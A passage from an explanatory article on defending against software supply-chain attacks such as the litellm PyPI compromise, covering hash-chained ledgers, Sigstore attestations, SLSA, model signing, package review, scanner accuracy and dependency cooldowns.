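where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, record_i is the i-th record and || means joining two strings of bytes end to end. Each hash thus depends on its own record and on the hash before it, and through that on every earlier record. The newest hash is called the head. Python's standard library is enough to compute it:

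```python
import hashlib

head = b"\0" * 32            # an agreed starting value, h_0
for record in records:       # each record is a string of bytes
    head = hashlib.sha256(head + record).digest()
```

Suppose the ledger has 100 records and somebody alters record 40. This changes the hashes of records 40 to 100, so anyone who runs the script will notice a mismatch if the old hashes are still in the file. But the person who altered the record can also use the script to replace h_40 to h_100 in well under a second, which makes the ledger consistent with itself again.

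Others can detect her change if they have a copy of an old head that she can't reach. A colleague who wrote down h_60 last month can recompute it from the altered file and will get a different value. Someone who saved only h_39 will see no difference, because the first 39 records are unchanged, and someone who never saved a head has nothing to compare. The chain therefore exposes a rewrite only to people who hold a head from the altered record or later. The original record can't be recovered from the chain, so the team also needs backups.

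The team should regularly send the head somewhere the ledger's keeper doesn't control. A daily email to another department would do. If it goes out at midnight, somebody could still rewrite that afternoon's records unnoticed before then, but this is a much smaller problem than being able to rewrite last year's.

### Proofs for a large log

The chain is enough for a few thousand records, since anyone can download the whole file and check it. Public transparency logs are too big for that. To check that record 3 is in a plain chain of a million records, our researcher would have to fetch almost all the records after it.

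Transparency logs, including the one run by the signing project Sigstore, use a Merkle tree instead. The log hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash remains, which is called the root. With eight records the tree looks like this, where h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together:

```
                  root
              /          \
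         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The researcher has record 3 and a copy of the root that she trusts. To prove that the record is in the tree, the log sends her three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She then does the following:

1. She hashes record 3 to get h3.
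2. She joins h3 and h4 and hashes them to get h34.
3. She joins h12 and h34 and hashes them to get h1234.
4. She joins h1234 and h5678, hashes them and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, the record is in the log. This list of hashes is an inclusion proof, and nobody knows a practical way to forge one for a record that isn't there. (Real logs also add a different marker byte to records and to pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.)

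Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Starting from one record, twenty doublings give 1,048,576, so with a million records the proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The researcher can trust the proof only if she can trust her copy of the root. A dishonest operator could keep two trees and show her a root that nobody else sees, so people who rely on a log have to compare roots with each other. They also have to save old roots, because they need last month's root to check, with another short list of hashes, that today's tree still contains last month's tree unchanged.

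### Which machines installed it, and when?

On the day of the litellm attack, many teams had no record of whether they had installed a bad version. `pip show litellm` gives only the version currently installed. If a developer installed the compromised version 1.82.8 and later replaced it with a clean one, the command shows the clean one, even though the malware may already have sent off the developer's keys. Datadog Security Labs therefore advised treating all credentials as exposed on every machine or automated job that had installed a bad version, and looking for more than the package itself.

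LiteLLM published two scripts from a community member that search the logs of an organisation's automated GitHub and GitLab jobs for the version numbers of the malicious releases. The scripts are a sensible emergency measure, but they don't cover laptops, and they skip any job whose log is missing, so that job looks clean. They also search a fixed window, which by default ends at 12:44 UTC. LiteLLM wrote that the malware was available for about 40 minutes from 10:39, which falls within that window. PyPI, however, gave the time from upload to quarantine as 2 hours and 32 minutes. If that count starts with the first upload, the malware was available until about 13:11, and the default search misses the last 27 minutes.

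A team with a ledger can avoid guessing at a window. Besides its decisions, it records every installation, with the time, the machine and the file's name, version and hash. After the attack it loads these records into SQLite, a small database that comes with Python, and asks:

```sql
SELECT machine, MIN(time) AS first_install, COUNT(*) AS installs
FROM installations
WHERE name = 'litellm' AND version IN ('1.82.7', '1.82.8')
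GROUP BY machine
ORDER BY first_install;
```

For an invented team, the answer might be:

| machine | first_install | installs |
|---|---|---|
| build-04 | 2026-03-24 10:58 | 3 |
| eval-02 | 2026-03-24 11:21 | 1 |

The team now knows that it must isolate two machines and replace every credential that was on build-04 at or after 10:58 or on eval-02 at or after 11:21. It should run a second search by hash, in case somebody copied the malicious file into another project under a different name.

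The installer has to send its record to another machine before the package can run, because malware on build-04 could otherwise delete the record of its own installation. An empty search result rules out only installations that went through the gate. A ledger connected only to build servers would have had no entry for the laptop at FutureSearch, so a team with such a ledger would still need to search its laptops separately.

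The team may have admitted litellm 1.82.8 to build-04 under a standing rule to accept new litellm releases. Every field in the entry would then be correct: the package came from PyPI, the hash matched the file, and J. Abel had approved the rule in January. The chain would protect the entry against tampering for years, but the team would still have admitted malware. Requiring stronger evidence doesn't always help. A careful reviewer of the malicious xinference release might truthfully have written "package matches source" and let it in.

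## The case for verifying origin

The invented ledger entry for litellm 1.82.8 correctly listed PyPI as the package's source. But PyPI distributes packages without building them, and it accepts files from anyone with the right token. People who insist on proof of origin want evidence of how the file was made, in a form that somebody with a stolen token can't produce.

Several organisations are working to make origin verifiable. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, hosts both Sigstore, which runs free signing services, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for describing and protecting builds. PyPI's security staff have built Sigstore's signatures into the registry. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose contributors include people from Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, wants producers to sign models too.

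The argument for verifying origin fits the attacks on litellm and telnyx well. The attackers used stolen tokens to upload malware straight to PyPI under the right names and with valid hashes, so an installer couldn't tell it from a genuine release. If genuine releases carry a signed record of the pipeline that published them, an installer can detect an upload that lacks one. It can also detect an impostor package, because the record names a repository other than the real project's. This check works on the first download and doesn't depend on anyone recognising the malware.

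### Publishing without a stored token

Trusted Publishing removes the need for the kind of permanent token that those attackers stole. A maintainer first registers the workflow that may publish the project with PyPI, for example `release.yml` in the GitHub repository pypa/sampleproject. At each release, GitHub gives the running workflow a signed identity token, in the standard OpenID Connect format, that identifies the repository and workflow. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which verifies GitHub's signature, looks for projects that have registered the workflow, and returns an upload token for them. According to PyPI, the upload token expires after 15 minutes.

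With Trusted Publishing, the build machine's environment variables contain no long-lived publishing token, but an attacker inside the workflow while it publishes can still take the identity token and use it until it expires. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* therefore advises maintainers to guard the workflow as they would guard a token. Ideally, the publishing job only fetches the finished files from a separate build job and uploads them. If only that job may request an identity token, a compromised scanner in another job, such as Trivy at LiteLLM, can't get one.

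In *Attestations* (2024), Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build the system, counted 19,578 projects with a registered publisher. PyPI (2025) reported more than 50,000 by the end of 2025.

Trusted Publishing alone gives the person who installs a package no proof of its origin. PyPI has a record of which workflow uploaded the file, but it can't publish the identity token because the token is a secret credential. It could publish the workflow's name, but users would then have to trust PyPI to report it correctly. Sigstore's signatures let users verify the file's origin themselves.

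### One signed release, step by step

PyPI uses version 4.0.0 of sampleproject, from November 2024, as its worked example. The release went like this:

1. GitHub gave the workflow an identity token, which identified it as `release.yml` on the main branch of pypa/sampleproject.
2. The workflow generated a new pair of keys. It sent the public key and the identity token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
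3. Fulcio checked the token and issued a certificate tying the public key to that workflow. The certificate was valid from 22:37:07 to 22:47:07 UTC on 6 November.
4. The workflow put the wheel's name and its SHA-256 hash, c23e447e…, into a short statement and signed the statement with the private key. It no longer needed the key after that.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log, recorded the signature at 22:37:08, one second after the certificate became valid. It returned an inclusion proof of twelve hashes.
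6. The workflow uploaded the wheel to PyPI together with the signed statement and the certificate. PyPI checked them against the project's registered publisher and now serves them alongside the file.

An attestation consists of a signed statement and the material for checking it. PEP 740, a Python standard, defines how a registry receives and serves attestations. PyPI accepts two kinds, publish attestations and SLSA provenance. A publish attestation shows which Trusted Publisher published the file. Its statement contains little more than the file's name and hash because the certificate holds the rest. The certificate for sampleproject, for example, includes the commit from which the workflow ran, 621e4974…. SLSA provenance traces the file to its source and describes the build. Maintainers who use Trusted Publishing with the official GitHub publishing action get publish attestations by default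 and have no keys to manage.

The log is needed because the certificate expires after ten minutes. Someone who checks the release two years later can't tell from the signature alone whether the workflow signed it while the certificate was valid, but the log's record of the time shows whether it did. A project can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

Users still have to trust GitHub to identify workflows correctly and Fulcio to issue certificates to the right parties. Sigstore therefore keeps a second public log of the certificates Fulcio issues, and PyPI accepts an attestation only with proofs of inclusion from both logs. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* compares this arrangement to HTTPS, where browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm that a website's key belongs to its domain.

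### What the consumer has to check

Suppose our researcher downloads the sampleproject wheel and its attestation. She should check four things:

- **Hash:** the file's SHA-256 hash matches the one in the signed statement.
- **Signature:** the public key in the certificate verifies the signature, the certificate comes from Sigstore, and the log shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.
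- **Identity:** the certificate belongs to the workflow she expects, `release.yml` in pypa/sampleproject.
- **Source repository:** the build used source code from the repository she expects.

The signer's identity and the source repository usually belong to the same project, but not always. A project can call a shared workflow from somebody else's repository, as Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, a study of signing evidence in five registries. The certificate then names the other repository as the signer and records the source repository in a separate field.

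Anybody can get a valid signature, so a package that many people would call "verified" may still be malicious. An attacker can copy sampleproject into his own repository, add malware and run a workflow there. Fulcio will issue him a genuine certificate, because the workflow really is his, and Rekor will log the signature. If he publishes the result under a look-alike name, the hash and the signature will both be correct. Only checking the signature against the expected identity or repository will reveal the attack. A gate that accepts any valid signature would therefore admit every typosquatter who signs his package.

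The researcher can't take the expected identity from the attestation she is checking, since it would always match. She can look up the repository on the project's own website, or accept the first identity she sees and treat any later change as suspicious. The second approach, called trust on first use, protects her only if the first release she saw was genuine.

A lock file is a convenient place to record a package's expected publisher. Besides the hash, the entry for the attrs package can include its publisher, which is the workflow `pypi-package.yml` in the GitHub repository python-attrs/attrs. If someone with a stolen token uploads a new version of attrs by hand, the publisher's details will disappear when the team updates its lock file, and a reviewer can see this in the proposed change. Brett Cannon, who wrote the lock file standard, made this argument in *Why pylock.toml includes digital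 attestations* on his blog, snarky.ca. This check depends on someone reading changes to lock files, which run to hundreds of lines. A script would be more dependable, and Cannon notes that it wouldn't take much code.

The researcher can check one file by hand with pypi-attestations, an experimental command-line tool described in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. She gives it the file's name and the address of the repository she expects the file to come from, and it checks the file against the attestation that PyPI serves.

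A policy can also be too strict. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever the full signing identity changes between releases. The rule flagged 75.8 per cent of the packages with at least two signed releases, largely because the full identity includes the Git branch or tag. A project that publishes version 4.0.0 from the tag v4.0.0 and 4.0.1 from v4.0.1 would trigger an alert at every release, and a team would soon stop reading the alerts. A better policy would require the same repository and workflow each time but accept any of the project's usual release tags.

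The gate also has to check the same files that the installer will use. If a script verifies one set of packages and pip then works out the dependencies again, pip may pick a version released in between. *Verifies pypi-attestations in a build pipeline*, the description of a small third-party checker, warns of this problem. Using a lock file with hashes prevents it.

### How well the build was protected

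An attestation can identify the right workflow even if an attacker interfered with the build. SLSA's Build Track therefore grades builds by how hard they are to interfere with. Level 1 requires only a record of how the package was built. Level 2 requires the build to run on a hosted platform, such as GitHub Actions, which must authenticate the record. Provenance on npm reaches Level 2.

According to SLSA, Level 2 is already effective against dependency confusion. The stranger who registered torchtriton on PyPI could not have produced provenance from PyTorch's repository. But PyTorch's users would have been safe only if their installers had required provenance from that repository, because the stranger could have signed the package from a different one.

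Level 3 requires isolation, meaning that one build must not be able to plant files in a cache that another build uses, and no build step may reach the key that signs the provenance. The Ultralytics attacker got in by poisoning a cache, a route that a platform meeting this requirement would have blocked. According to SLSA, such a platform would also have blocked the route used against TanStack, a JavaScript project whose pipeline produced malicious releases with valid attestations in May 2026. A project on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing its own. Whoever controls the shared workflow must then be trustworthy, but a reviewer has only that party to examine instead of every developer who can edit a build script.

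The Build Track starts from whatever is in the repository. SLSA 1.2 also has a Source Track, which covers how a change got there: whether the branch was protected, whether the required reviews took place, and who was involved. If a team requires evidence on both source and build, an attacker who has taken over one maintainer's account would still have to get a change past the project's reviewers. This could have helped with xinference, if OX Security is right that the payload entered through a commit by an automated account.

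People who don't want to rely on the original build platform can repeat the build on their own machines and compare the results. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to do this automatically for 34,005 packages from PyPI, npm, RubyGems and Rust's registry crates.io, using only public information. Depending on the registry, between 53 and 87 per cent of the completed rebuilds matched the published package, apart from differences in things that don't run, such as timestamps or generated metadata.

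These figures leave out packages that couldn't be rebuilt at all, so the share of all packages that outsiders can confirm is lower. The main obstacle was finding the commit the maintainer had used to build the release, and an attestation can supply that commit. Signed packages did better, but Solarin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the better habits of projects that sign.

### How many packages are signed, and who checks

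The share of signed packages depends a lot on what one counts. PyPI reported that 17 per cent of the files uploaded in 2025, about 660,000, had an attestation. Solarin and colleagues counted packages instead, and found that only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent had an attestation for their newest release, depending on the registry. Registries contain many packages that nobody has updated for years, which lowers this figure. Among packages with at least four releases since April 2024, Santos-Grueiro found that 40 per cent on PyPI and 43 per cent on npm had provenance for at least one release.

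A team's dependencies probably resemble Santos-Grueiro's sample more than the whole registry, because teams mostly use packages that somebody still maintains. (The sample does favour projects that publish very often.) Even so, requiring an attestation for every package would exclude more than half of them. A team can enforce such a rule today for a handful of critical packages, but hardly for all 41 of Inspect's direct dependencies and the packages those depend on.

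Far fewer people check attestations than publish them. PyPI verifies them at upload, but neither pip nor uv (which includes uvx) verified them before installing a package, according to a Python Developer Tooling Handbook page written after the litellm attack. Trail of Bits wrote in 2024 that this "isn't an acceptable end state", because a signature protects only those who verify it, and was planning a way to plug verification into pip. Until installers verify attestations, a team has to add the check itself, for instance where packages enter its private mirror. Pulp, software for running such mirrors, can copy the attestations from PyPI along with the packages.

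JavaScript's installers are slightly more advanced. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has had an optional setting that rejects a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on.

The setting rarely blocks popular packages. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the newest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages with the setting on, 16 failed. An old release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of these failures. It was a security fix that its maintainers had published by hand to an older line. The failure rate was higher among recently updated packages, at 7.6 per cent. Some pnpm users wanted the tool to compare releases only within the same major version. This would let fixes like semver 6.3.1 through, but it would also have admitted the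 malicious axios 0.30.4, which the attacker published on an older line.

The benefit is also limited, because pnpm can detect missing evidence only if an earlier release had some. Santos-Grueiro reviewed npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found that only 17.5 per cent of the attacked packages had an earlier release with such evidence. The same limit would have applied to litellm, which had not yet adopted Trusted Publishing when it was attacked. The claim that releases from outside the normal pipeline become detectable therefore holds only for packages with a history of signing, though wider signing would increase their share.

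Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed attacks that used stolen credentials. In these, pnpm's rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding evidence, because the rule compares how strong the evidence is and not whose it is. Accepting any valid signature has the same weakness. The remedy is again to check for the expected identity, since an attacker who has only a publishing token can't sign as the project's own workflow.

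### Signing a model

Google argued in 2023 that origin matters for models because nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether someone has built bad behaviour into it. A reviewer can at least read a Python package. Google proposed treating training as a kind of build and the training data as a dependency, so that the methods used for packages would also apply to models.

Software-signing methods don't carry over directly to models, because a model is usually a folder of files. The folder contains the weights (often split into several very large files), a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works on. If the producer signed each file separately, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer. Every signature would be valid, although the producer never released that combination and the model might answer quite differently.

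The producer therefore lists every file and its hash in a manifest, and signs the manifest once. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives further reasons for this design. A computer can hash many files at the same time and can hash extremely large ones in portions. A user who needs only some of the files can check just those, for example when a producer offers the same weights both as pickles and in safetensors, a format that holds no code, and the user wants only the safetensors files.

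Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for such signatures. The signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format and nobody has to repackage the model. Producers can sign with Sigstore, with their company's certificates or with an ordinary key pair. With Sigstore, the commands look like this:

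```
model_signing sign MODEL_PATH

model_signing verify MODEL_PATH \
    --signature SIGNATURE_FILE \
    --identity EXPECTED_IDENTITY \
    --identity_provider PROVIDER
```

To sign, the tool hashes the files, writes the manifest and signs it as sampleproject's workflow does, with a short-lived certificate and a log entry. To verify, it checks the signature and the identity, hashes the files on the user's disk and compares each hash with the manifest. Any mismatch makes the check fail. The user supplies the expected identity in the command, so she must decide beforehand whose signature she will accept.

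The timing of signing and verification also matters. If a company signs a model only at publication, an insider could swap the weights between training and signing, and the signature would cover the swapped version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends, and again at publication. Users should verify the signature after downloading the model, and preferably again just before loading it, because someone could have changed the files on disk since the first check.

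NVIDIA's NGC catalogue is the clearest adopter of signing among model hubs. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model of its own that it publishes there. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, said its developers had designed the tool so that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face could build it in. The announcement proposed that hubs verify models on upload and show the result on each model's page, but neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face had announced such a feature at that point. For a model from Hugging Face, our researcher should therefore expect to rely on the commit identifier and on hashes she has recorded herself, unless the producer includes a signature file.

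CoSAI would like producers to sign claims about a model as well as its files, such as what data it was trained on or what it scored on a benchmark. The signature would prove who made the claim, and a user who found it to be false could stop trusting that producer, though this wouldn't help people who had already relied on it. Google suggested having the build platform certify the training process, as it does for packages, but existing platforms such as GitHub Actions suit only models small enough to train without special processors. For a large model, a signature normally shows who released it, but not how they trained it or whether they trained it to misbehave.

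### Signing a dataset

A dataset is also a collection of files, so the same kind of manifest can cover it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues include datasets among the files that one signature can protect. When *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presented the tool, signing datasets on their own was still only planned.

If the publisher of the false-belief questions signed them, the researcher's check would detect any later change to the answer about Hannah's sweater, but not an answer that was already wrong when the publisher signed.

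Datasets are also difficult to verify in practice because people rarely use them exactly as published. Once the researcher removes duplicate questions, the publisher's signature no longer matches her files. CoSAI proposes a chain of signatures, in which she verifies the original, makes her changes, and signs the new version with a reference to the original. Anyone who uses her dataset can then check both signatures and compare the two versions to see which questions she removed.

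## The case for inspecting or waiting

Our researcher could learn who published litellm's next release from a valid signature, but not what the release contains. Supporters of inspection want a team to examine a release before using it, or to pay a company to do so. Supporters of waiting want a cooldown, a rule that keeps a new release out until it has been public for a set time, in the hope that somebody else will have reported any malware by then.

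### A mirror with a quarantine

A team that inspects releases usually holds them in a private mirror, a server with its own copies of packages, until the inspection is done. The team sets its installers to fetch only from the mirror and preferably blocks the public registries at the firewall, since a launcher like uvx might otherwise go straight to PyPI. The mirror serves only what is on an allow-list and quarantines everything else.

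An allow-list of package names can stop a mistyped `inpsect-ai` but not a hijacked release, because a team that used litellm would have approved that name long before the package was hijacked in March 2026. The list therefore needs to include versions, and preferably hashes.

Suppose the team had such a mirror on 24 March 2026, with litellm 1.82.6 on the list. The malicious 1.82.8 might have met the gate like this:

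1. A build asks for the newest litellm. The mirror serves 1.82.6 and puts 1.82.8 in quarantine.
2. A script unzips both wheels without installing either and lists the files that differ. One is a new `.pth` file.
3. A scanner searches the changed files for code that runs at installation or startup, disguised text and unfamiliar network addresses. It ought to flag the `.pth` file, which launches a second Python process.
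4. A reviewer looks for that file in litellm's source repository and can't find it.
5. She rejects the release and records the reason and the hash in the admission ledger.

If the release had been clean, she would have added it to the allow-list. The malicious xinference payload may also have been in the source. If so, she would have found nothing odd in step 4 and would have had to read the code.

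### Reviews that other people can reuse

Few teams can read all the code they use. The Firefox browser's Rust code used almost four hundred outside packages, according to a Mozilla announcement published by LWN. Mozilla had no systematic way to audit them, so it built cargo-vet with several partners. The tool records who has reviewed which Rust package and blocks code that nobody has reviewed.

The record is a text file in the project's own repository. LWN's *Vetting the cargo* gives a sample entry in which an auditor, Alice, certifies version 1.0 of the package left-pad as "safe-to-deploy".

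Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two grades for packages. A "safe-to-run" package can run on a developer's machine without surprises such as reading unrelated files or mining cryptocurrency. A "safe-to-deploy" package also won't introduce a serious vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input. Neither grade requires the auditor to check all the package's logic.

cargo-vet saves work in two main ways. Once someone has audited version 1.0, the next reviewer need only read the difference between 1.0 and 1.1. A project can also import another organisation's audits. In an example from Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, a developer faces 2,033 lines of an unreviewed package, and importing Mozilla's audits cuts this to a 17-line difference. For such updates, the Aranya project tells its reviewers to watch for obfuscated code, hardcoded network addresses, compiled files and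 build scripts that download code. That list would have served well against most of the attacks of 2026.

According to Mozilla's *How it Works*, attackers have no central infrastructure to compromise, because cargo-vet fetches audits directly from each organisation the developer has chosen to trust. An attacker who broke into one of those organisations could still publish a false audit, and cargo-vet can't distinguish a careful audit from a careless one.

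A project that has just adopted cargo-vet can pass its first check without having reviewed anything, because developers can exempt all existing dependencies and review them later. That check therefore covers only what is added after that. Google's Fuchsia operating system project also uses cargo-vet to record packages that failed a review, and such a record overrides an exemption.

cargo-vet works only for Rust. A Python team can put the same information in its ledger (the reviewer, the two versions compared and the grade), but it has to arrange any sharing with other teams itself.

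### Building the package again

A reviewer who has read the source still doesn't know whether the published wheel was built from it, but she can build the wheel herself and compare the two. Solarin and colleagues found that over half of completed rebuilds matched when differences in non-executable content were ignored. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, White and colleagues, 2026) examines popular Python packages in more detail and shows how much the match rate depends on which differences are ignored.

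One study took up to five recent releases of each of 2,447 Python packages and left out those with compiled code, so packages like numpy are missing. It tried to rebuild the remaining 10,449 releases with two automatic tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. Macaron produced a wheel for 68.0 per cent of the releases, but only 15.4 per cent of those wheels were identical to the published file. For OSS Rebuild, the figures were 56.5 and 19.1 per cent. A strict comparison of hashes would therefore have confirmed about one release in ten with either tool.

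Most of the differences were harmless. A wheel contains one file that records which build tool made it, such as setuptools 75.6.0, and another that lists the hashes of all the other files. Rebuilding with a newer setuptools changes both files, even though the program is the same. Dietrich and colleagues wrote a tool, daleq4py, that ignores such details, along with comments and line endings in the code. Among rebuilds that started from matching source, it classed 60.2 per cent of Macaron's and 78.9 per cent of OSS Rebuild's as equivalent to the published wheels. That is between 34 and 42 per cent of the 10,449 releases, which is much more useful than one in ten but leaves most packages unconfirmed.

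Macaron failed most often because it couldn't find the source repository. Even the commit recorded in an attestation can be the wrong one to build from. For version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a package for faking the date in tests, the attestation recorded the commit that had started the release workflow. The workflow changed the version number after that commit, so Macaron built 1.5.1. Its developers have since fixed this. OSS Rebuild couldn't handle the build tool that litellm 1.83.13 uses.

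The experiment took about 24 days on one Mac. At that pace, a team with 500 dependencies could try both tools on all of them in little more than a day. When the team finds a mismatch, it should look at the differing files, because rejecting every mismatch would leave it with very little software.

### What scanners catch

Scanners cost much less than reviewers, but they can't easily distinguish malware from ordinary software because both call the same functions. For example, a build script and a malicious program may both start a shell command and send a web request.

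Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 scanners on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages from npm. Five results show the range of scanner performance. Counts marked "about" were calculated from the published rates.

| Scanner | When it raises an alarm | Malicious versions caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
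| Packj, without running the code | The package uses any of 56 sensitive functions | 98.7% | 6,234 |
| GuardDog | Mainly for install scripts, suspicious links, or private data that flows to the network | 89.9% | about 180 |
| GENIE | The code matches a strict pattern, such as three kinds of system data going to one address | 46.1% | about 7 |
| SocketAI (rebuilt from its paper) | A language model judges the code malicious after questioning its own first verdict | 44.4% | about 50 |
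| IntelGuard | The same language model judges it malicious after comparing it with known malware | 93.8% | 108 |

Packj catches nearly all malicious packages because it flags nearly every package. GuardDog, a free scanner from the monitoring company Datadog, performs far better overall and takes under three seconds per package.

On a registry, though, most uploads are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. For *One Detector Fits All* (2025), Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues collected 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days, or about 2,485 a day. On Guo and colleagues' benchmark, GuardDog flagged about 2.5 per cent of the harmless npm packages. At that rate it would raise some 60 false alarms a day on PyPI, whereas Montaruli and colleagues' own detector found 2.48 malicious packages a day. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, even though 97 per cent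 of GuardDog's alarms on the benchmark were correct. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because Guo and colleagues used popular packages, which set off more alarms than average ones. But it is consistent with PyPI's own scanning pilot, which began in 2020 and ended two years later after producing many false positives.

Montaruli and colleagues set their detector's threshold differently for a package registry and a company. On PyPI, they set it to flag about 0.1 per cent of harmless packages, which produced 2.18 false alarms a day. For a multinational software company, they allowed 10 per cent, but with only 1,596 packages to check, this produced 1.24 false alarms a day. One person can easily review that many, so a team can use a far more sensitive scanner than a registry can.

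*MalGuard* (2025) reports similar results from another live trial, which scanned 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over five weeks. The scanner flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 of them as malicious. Most of the other 31 were test demos, and six were pranks. Live trials like these can't show how much malware a scanner missed, because nobody has a complete list of the malicious packages. Measuring that requires a labelled collection, such as the 1,762 npm packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026). There the scanner PyGuard, using patterns learned from Python malware, caught 789 of 809 malicious packages and wrongly flagged 14 of 953 harmless ones.

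I would not expect a scanner to do as well against the next litellm.

In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, 80.3 per cent of the malicious versions used no evasion techniques, which the researchers attribute to npm not requiring a scan before publication. Attackers who expected a scanner would try harder to evade it. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules, those for install scripts and suspicious links, produced over 90 per cent of its detections. The install-script rule misses malware that runs on import, like the payload in lightning. Attackers on npm now have a reason to switch to such malware, because since July 2026 npm 12 has run a dependency's install scripts only if the user allows it (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026).

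### Letting others look first

A cooldown needs no scanner and no reviewer. Suppose our researcher had run this command on the day of the litellm attack:

```
pip install --uploaded-prior-to 2026-03-17 litellm
```

pip would have ignored every file uploaded after 17 March, including those of transitive dependencies, and installed the newest litellm that remained. Neither malicious version would have been a candidate. Richard Si, a pip developer, had announced the option in *What's new in pip 26.0* (2026), but at that point it accepted only fixed dates, so anyone who wanted a moving window had to keep changing the date. Since pip 26.1 she can write `P7D`, the standard notation for a period of seven days.

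Other tools have similar settings under different names. Nesbitt, who surveyed them, counted at least fourteen.

| Tool | Setting | Introduced | Default | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` | January 2026; relative periods from April 2026 | Off | The user leaves the option off for that install |
| uv | `--exclude-newer` | Relative periods from December 2025; fixed dates earlier | Off | The user sets a different limit for one package |
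| npm | `min-release-age` | February 2026 | Off | The user lists exceptions; npm 12 warns when the delay blocks a fix |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | September 2025 | One day, since April 2026 | `pnpm audit --fix` exempts the fixed version |
| Dependabot | `cooldown` | July 2025 | Three days, since July 2026 | Security updates skip the delay |

Unlike the others, Dependabot installs nothing on a developer's machine. It is GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates as pull requests, and its cooldown delays only those proposals. The cooldown does not protect a developer who runs `npm install` an hour after a malicious release. At FutureSearch, where uvx fetched litellm without anyone requesting it, the cooldown would have had to be set in uv.

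Whether a cooldown works also depends on which date the tool reads. Nesbitt found that, for components of GitHub workflows, Dependabot uses the date of the tagged commit, so a commit from 100 days ago passes a seven-day cooldown even if the release came out yesterday. The Trivy attackers copied old dates onto their forged commits, so this kind of check could have mistaken them for years-old code.

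Until GitHub changed the default, few projects used Dependabot's cooldown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories with a working Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them, or 9 per cent, had adopted a cooldown. Where they set a general delay, it was seven days in 64 per cent of cases, and few used the finer controls. At least 43 of the 135 adopted the cooldown in response to a warning from a tool that checks configuration files, such as zizmor. No repository permanently dropped it, although three Homebrew repositories removed it temporarily while their maintainers worked out why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests.

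GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) made a three-day delay on version updates the default for every project. This probably increased adoption more than persuasion could have.

Exemptions from a waiting period deserve some suspicion. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes builds that failed because caniuse-lite, a database of browser features, has a new release almost every day. It recommends exempting the package on the grounds that the risk is low for something that is only a database. But an attacker with the publishing token could put code in the next release, and reviewers have little reason to notice one more version of a package that changes daily.

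### "Waiting is not knowing"

Advocates favor cooldowns because they take little effort and don't require anyone to judge anything. In *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation called them a "set-and-forget" policy that lets users benefit from others' work reporting and removing malware. In September, Willison (2026) called them "our best defense right now", in the hope that an attack "will be spotted by someone else".

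Sonatype objects to this reliance on someone else. It has a commercial interest in the question because it sells Firewall, a product that inspects new releases, quarantines suspicious ones and lets the rest through. In Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, Aaron Linskens wrote that with a cooldown "time becomes a proxy for trust", and that it is a weak proxy because a package doesn't become safe by turning thirty days old. A cooldown also delays a trusted maintainer's urgent fix, because it can't distinguish the fix from an attacker's release. He does accept a short delay as "a reasonable safety net".

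Linskens is right that a delay does not itself identify malicious packages, and advocates of waiting mostly agree. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* concedes that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system. That is too pessimistic about compromised build systems if the malware is easy to notice. The Ultralytics attacker used the project's own build pipeline, but a three-day cooldown would still have kept out version 8.3.41 because the project removed it the next morning.

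His case for inspection is weaker than his case against waiting. The post gives no detection or false-alarm rates for Firewall, and the published rates for other scanners were measured largely on malware whose makers hadn't tried to hide it. Inspection also takes time, so a team whose reviewer needs two days to clear a quarantined release has a two-day cooldown even if it didn't want one.

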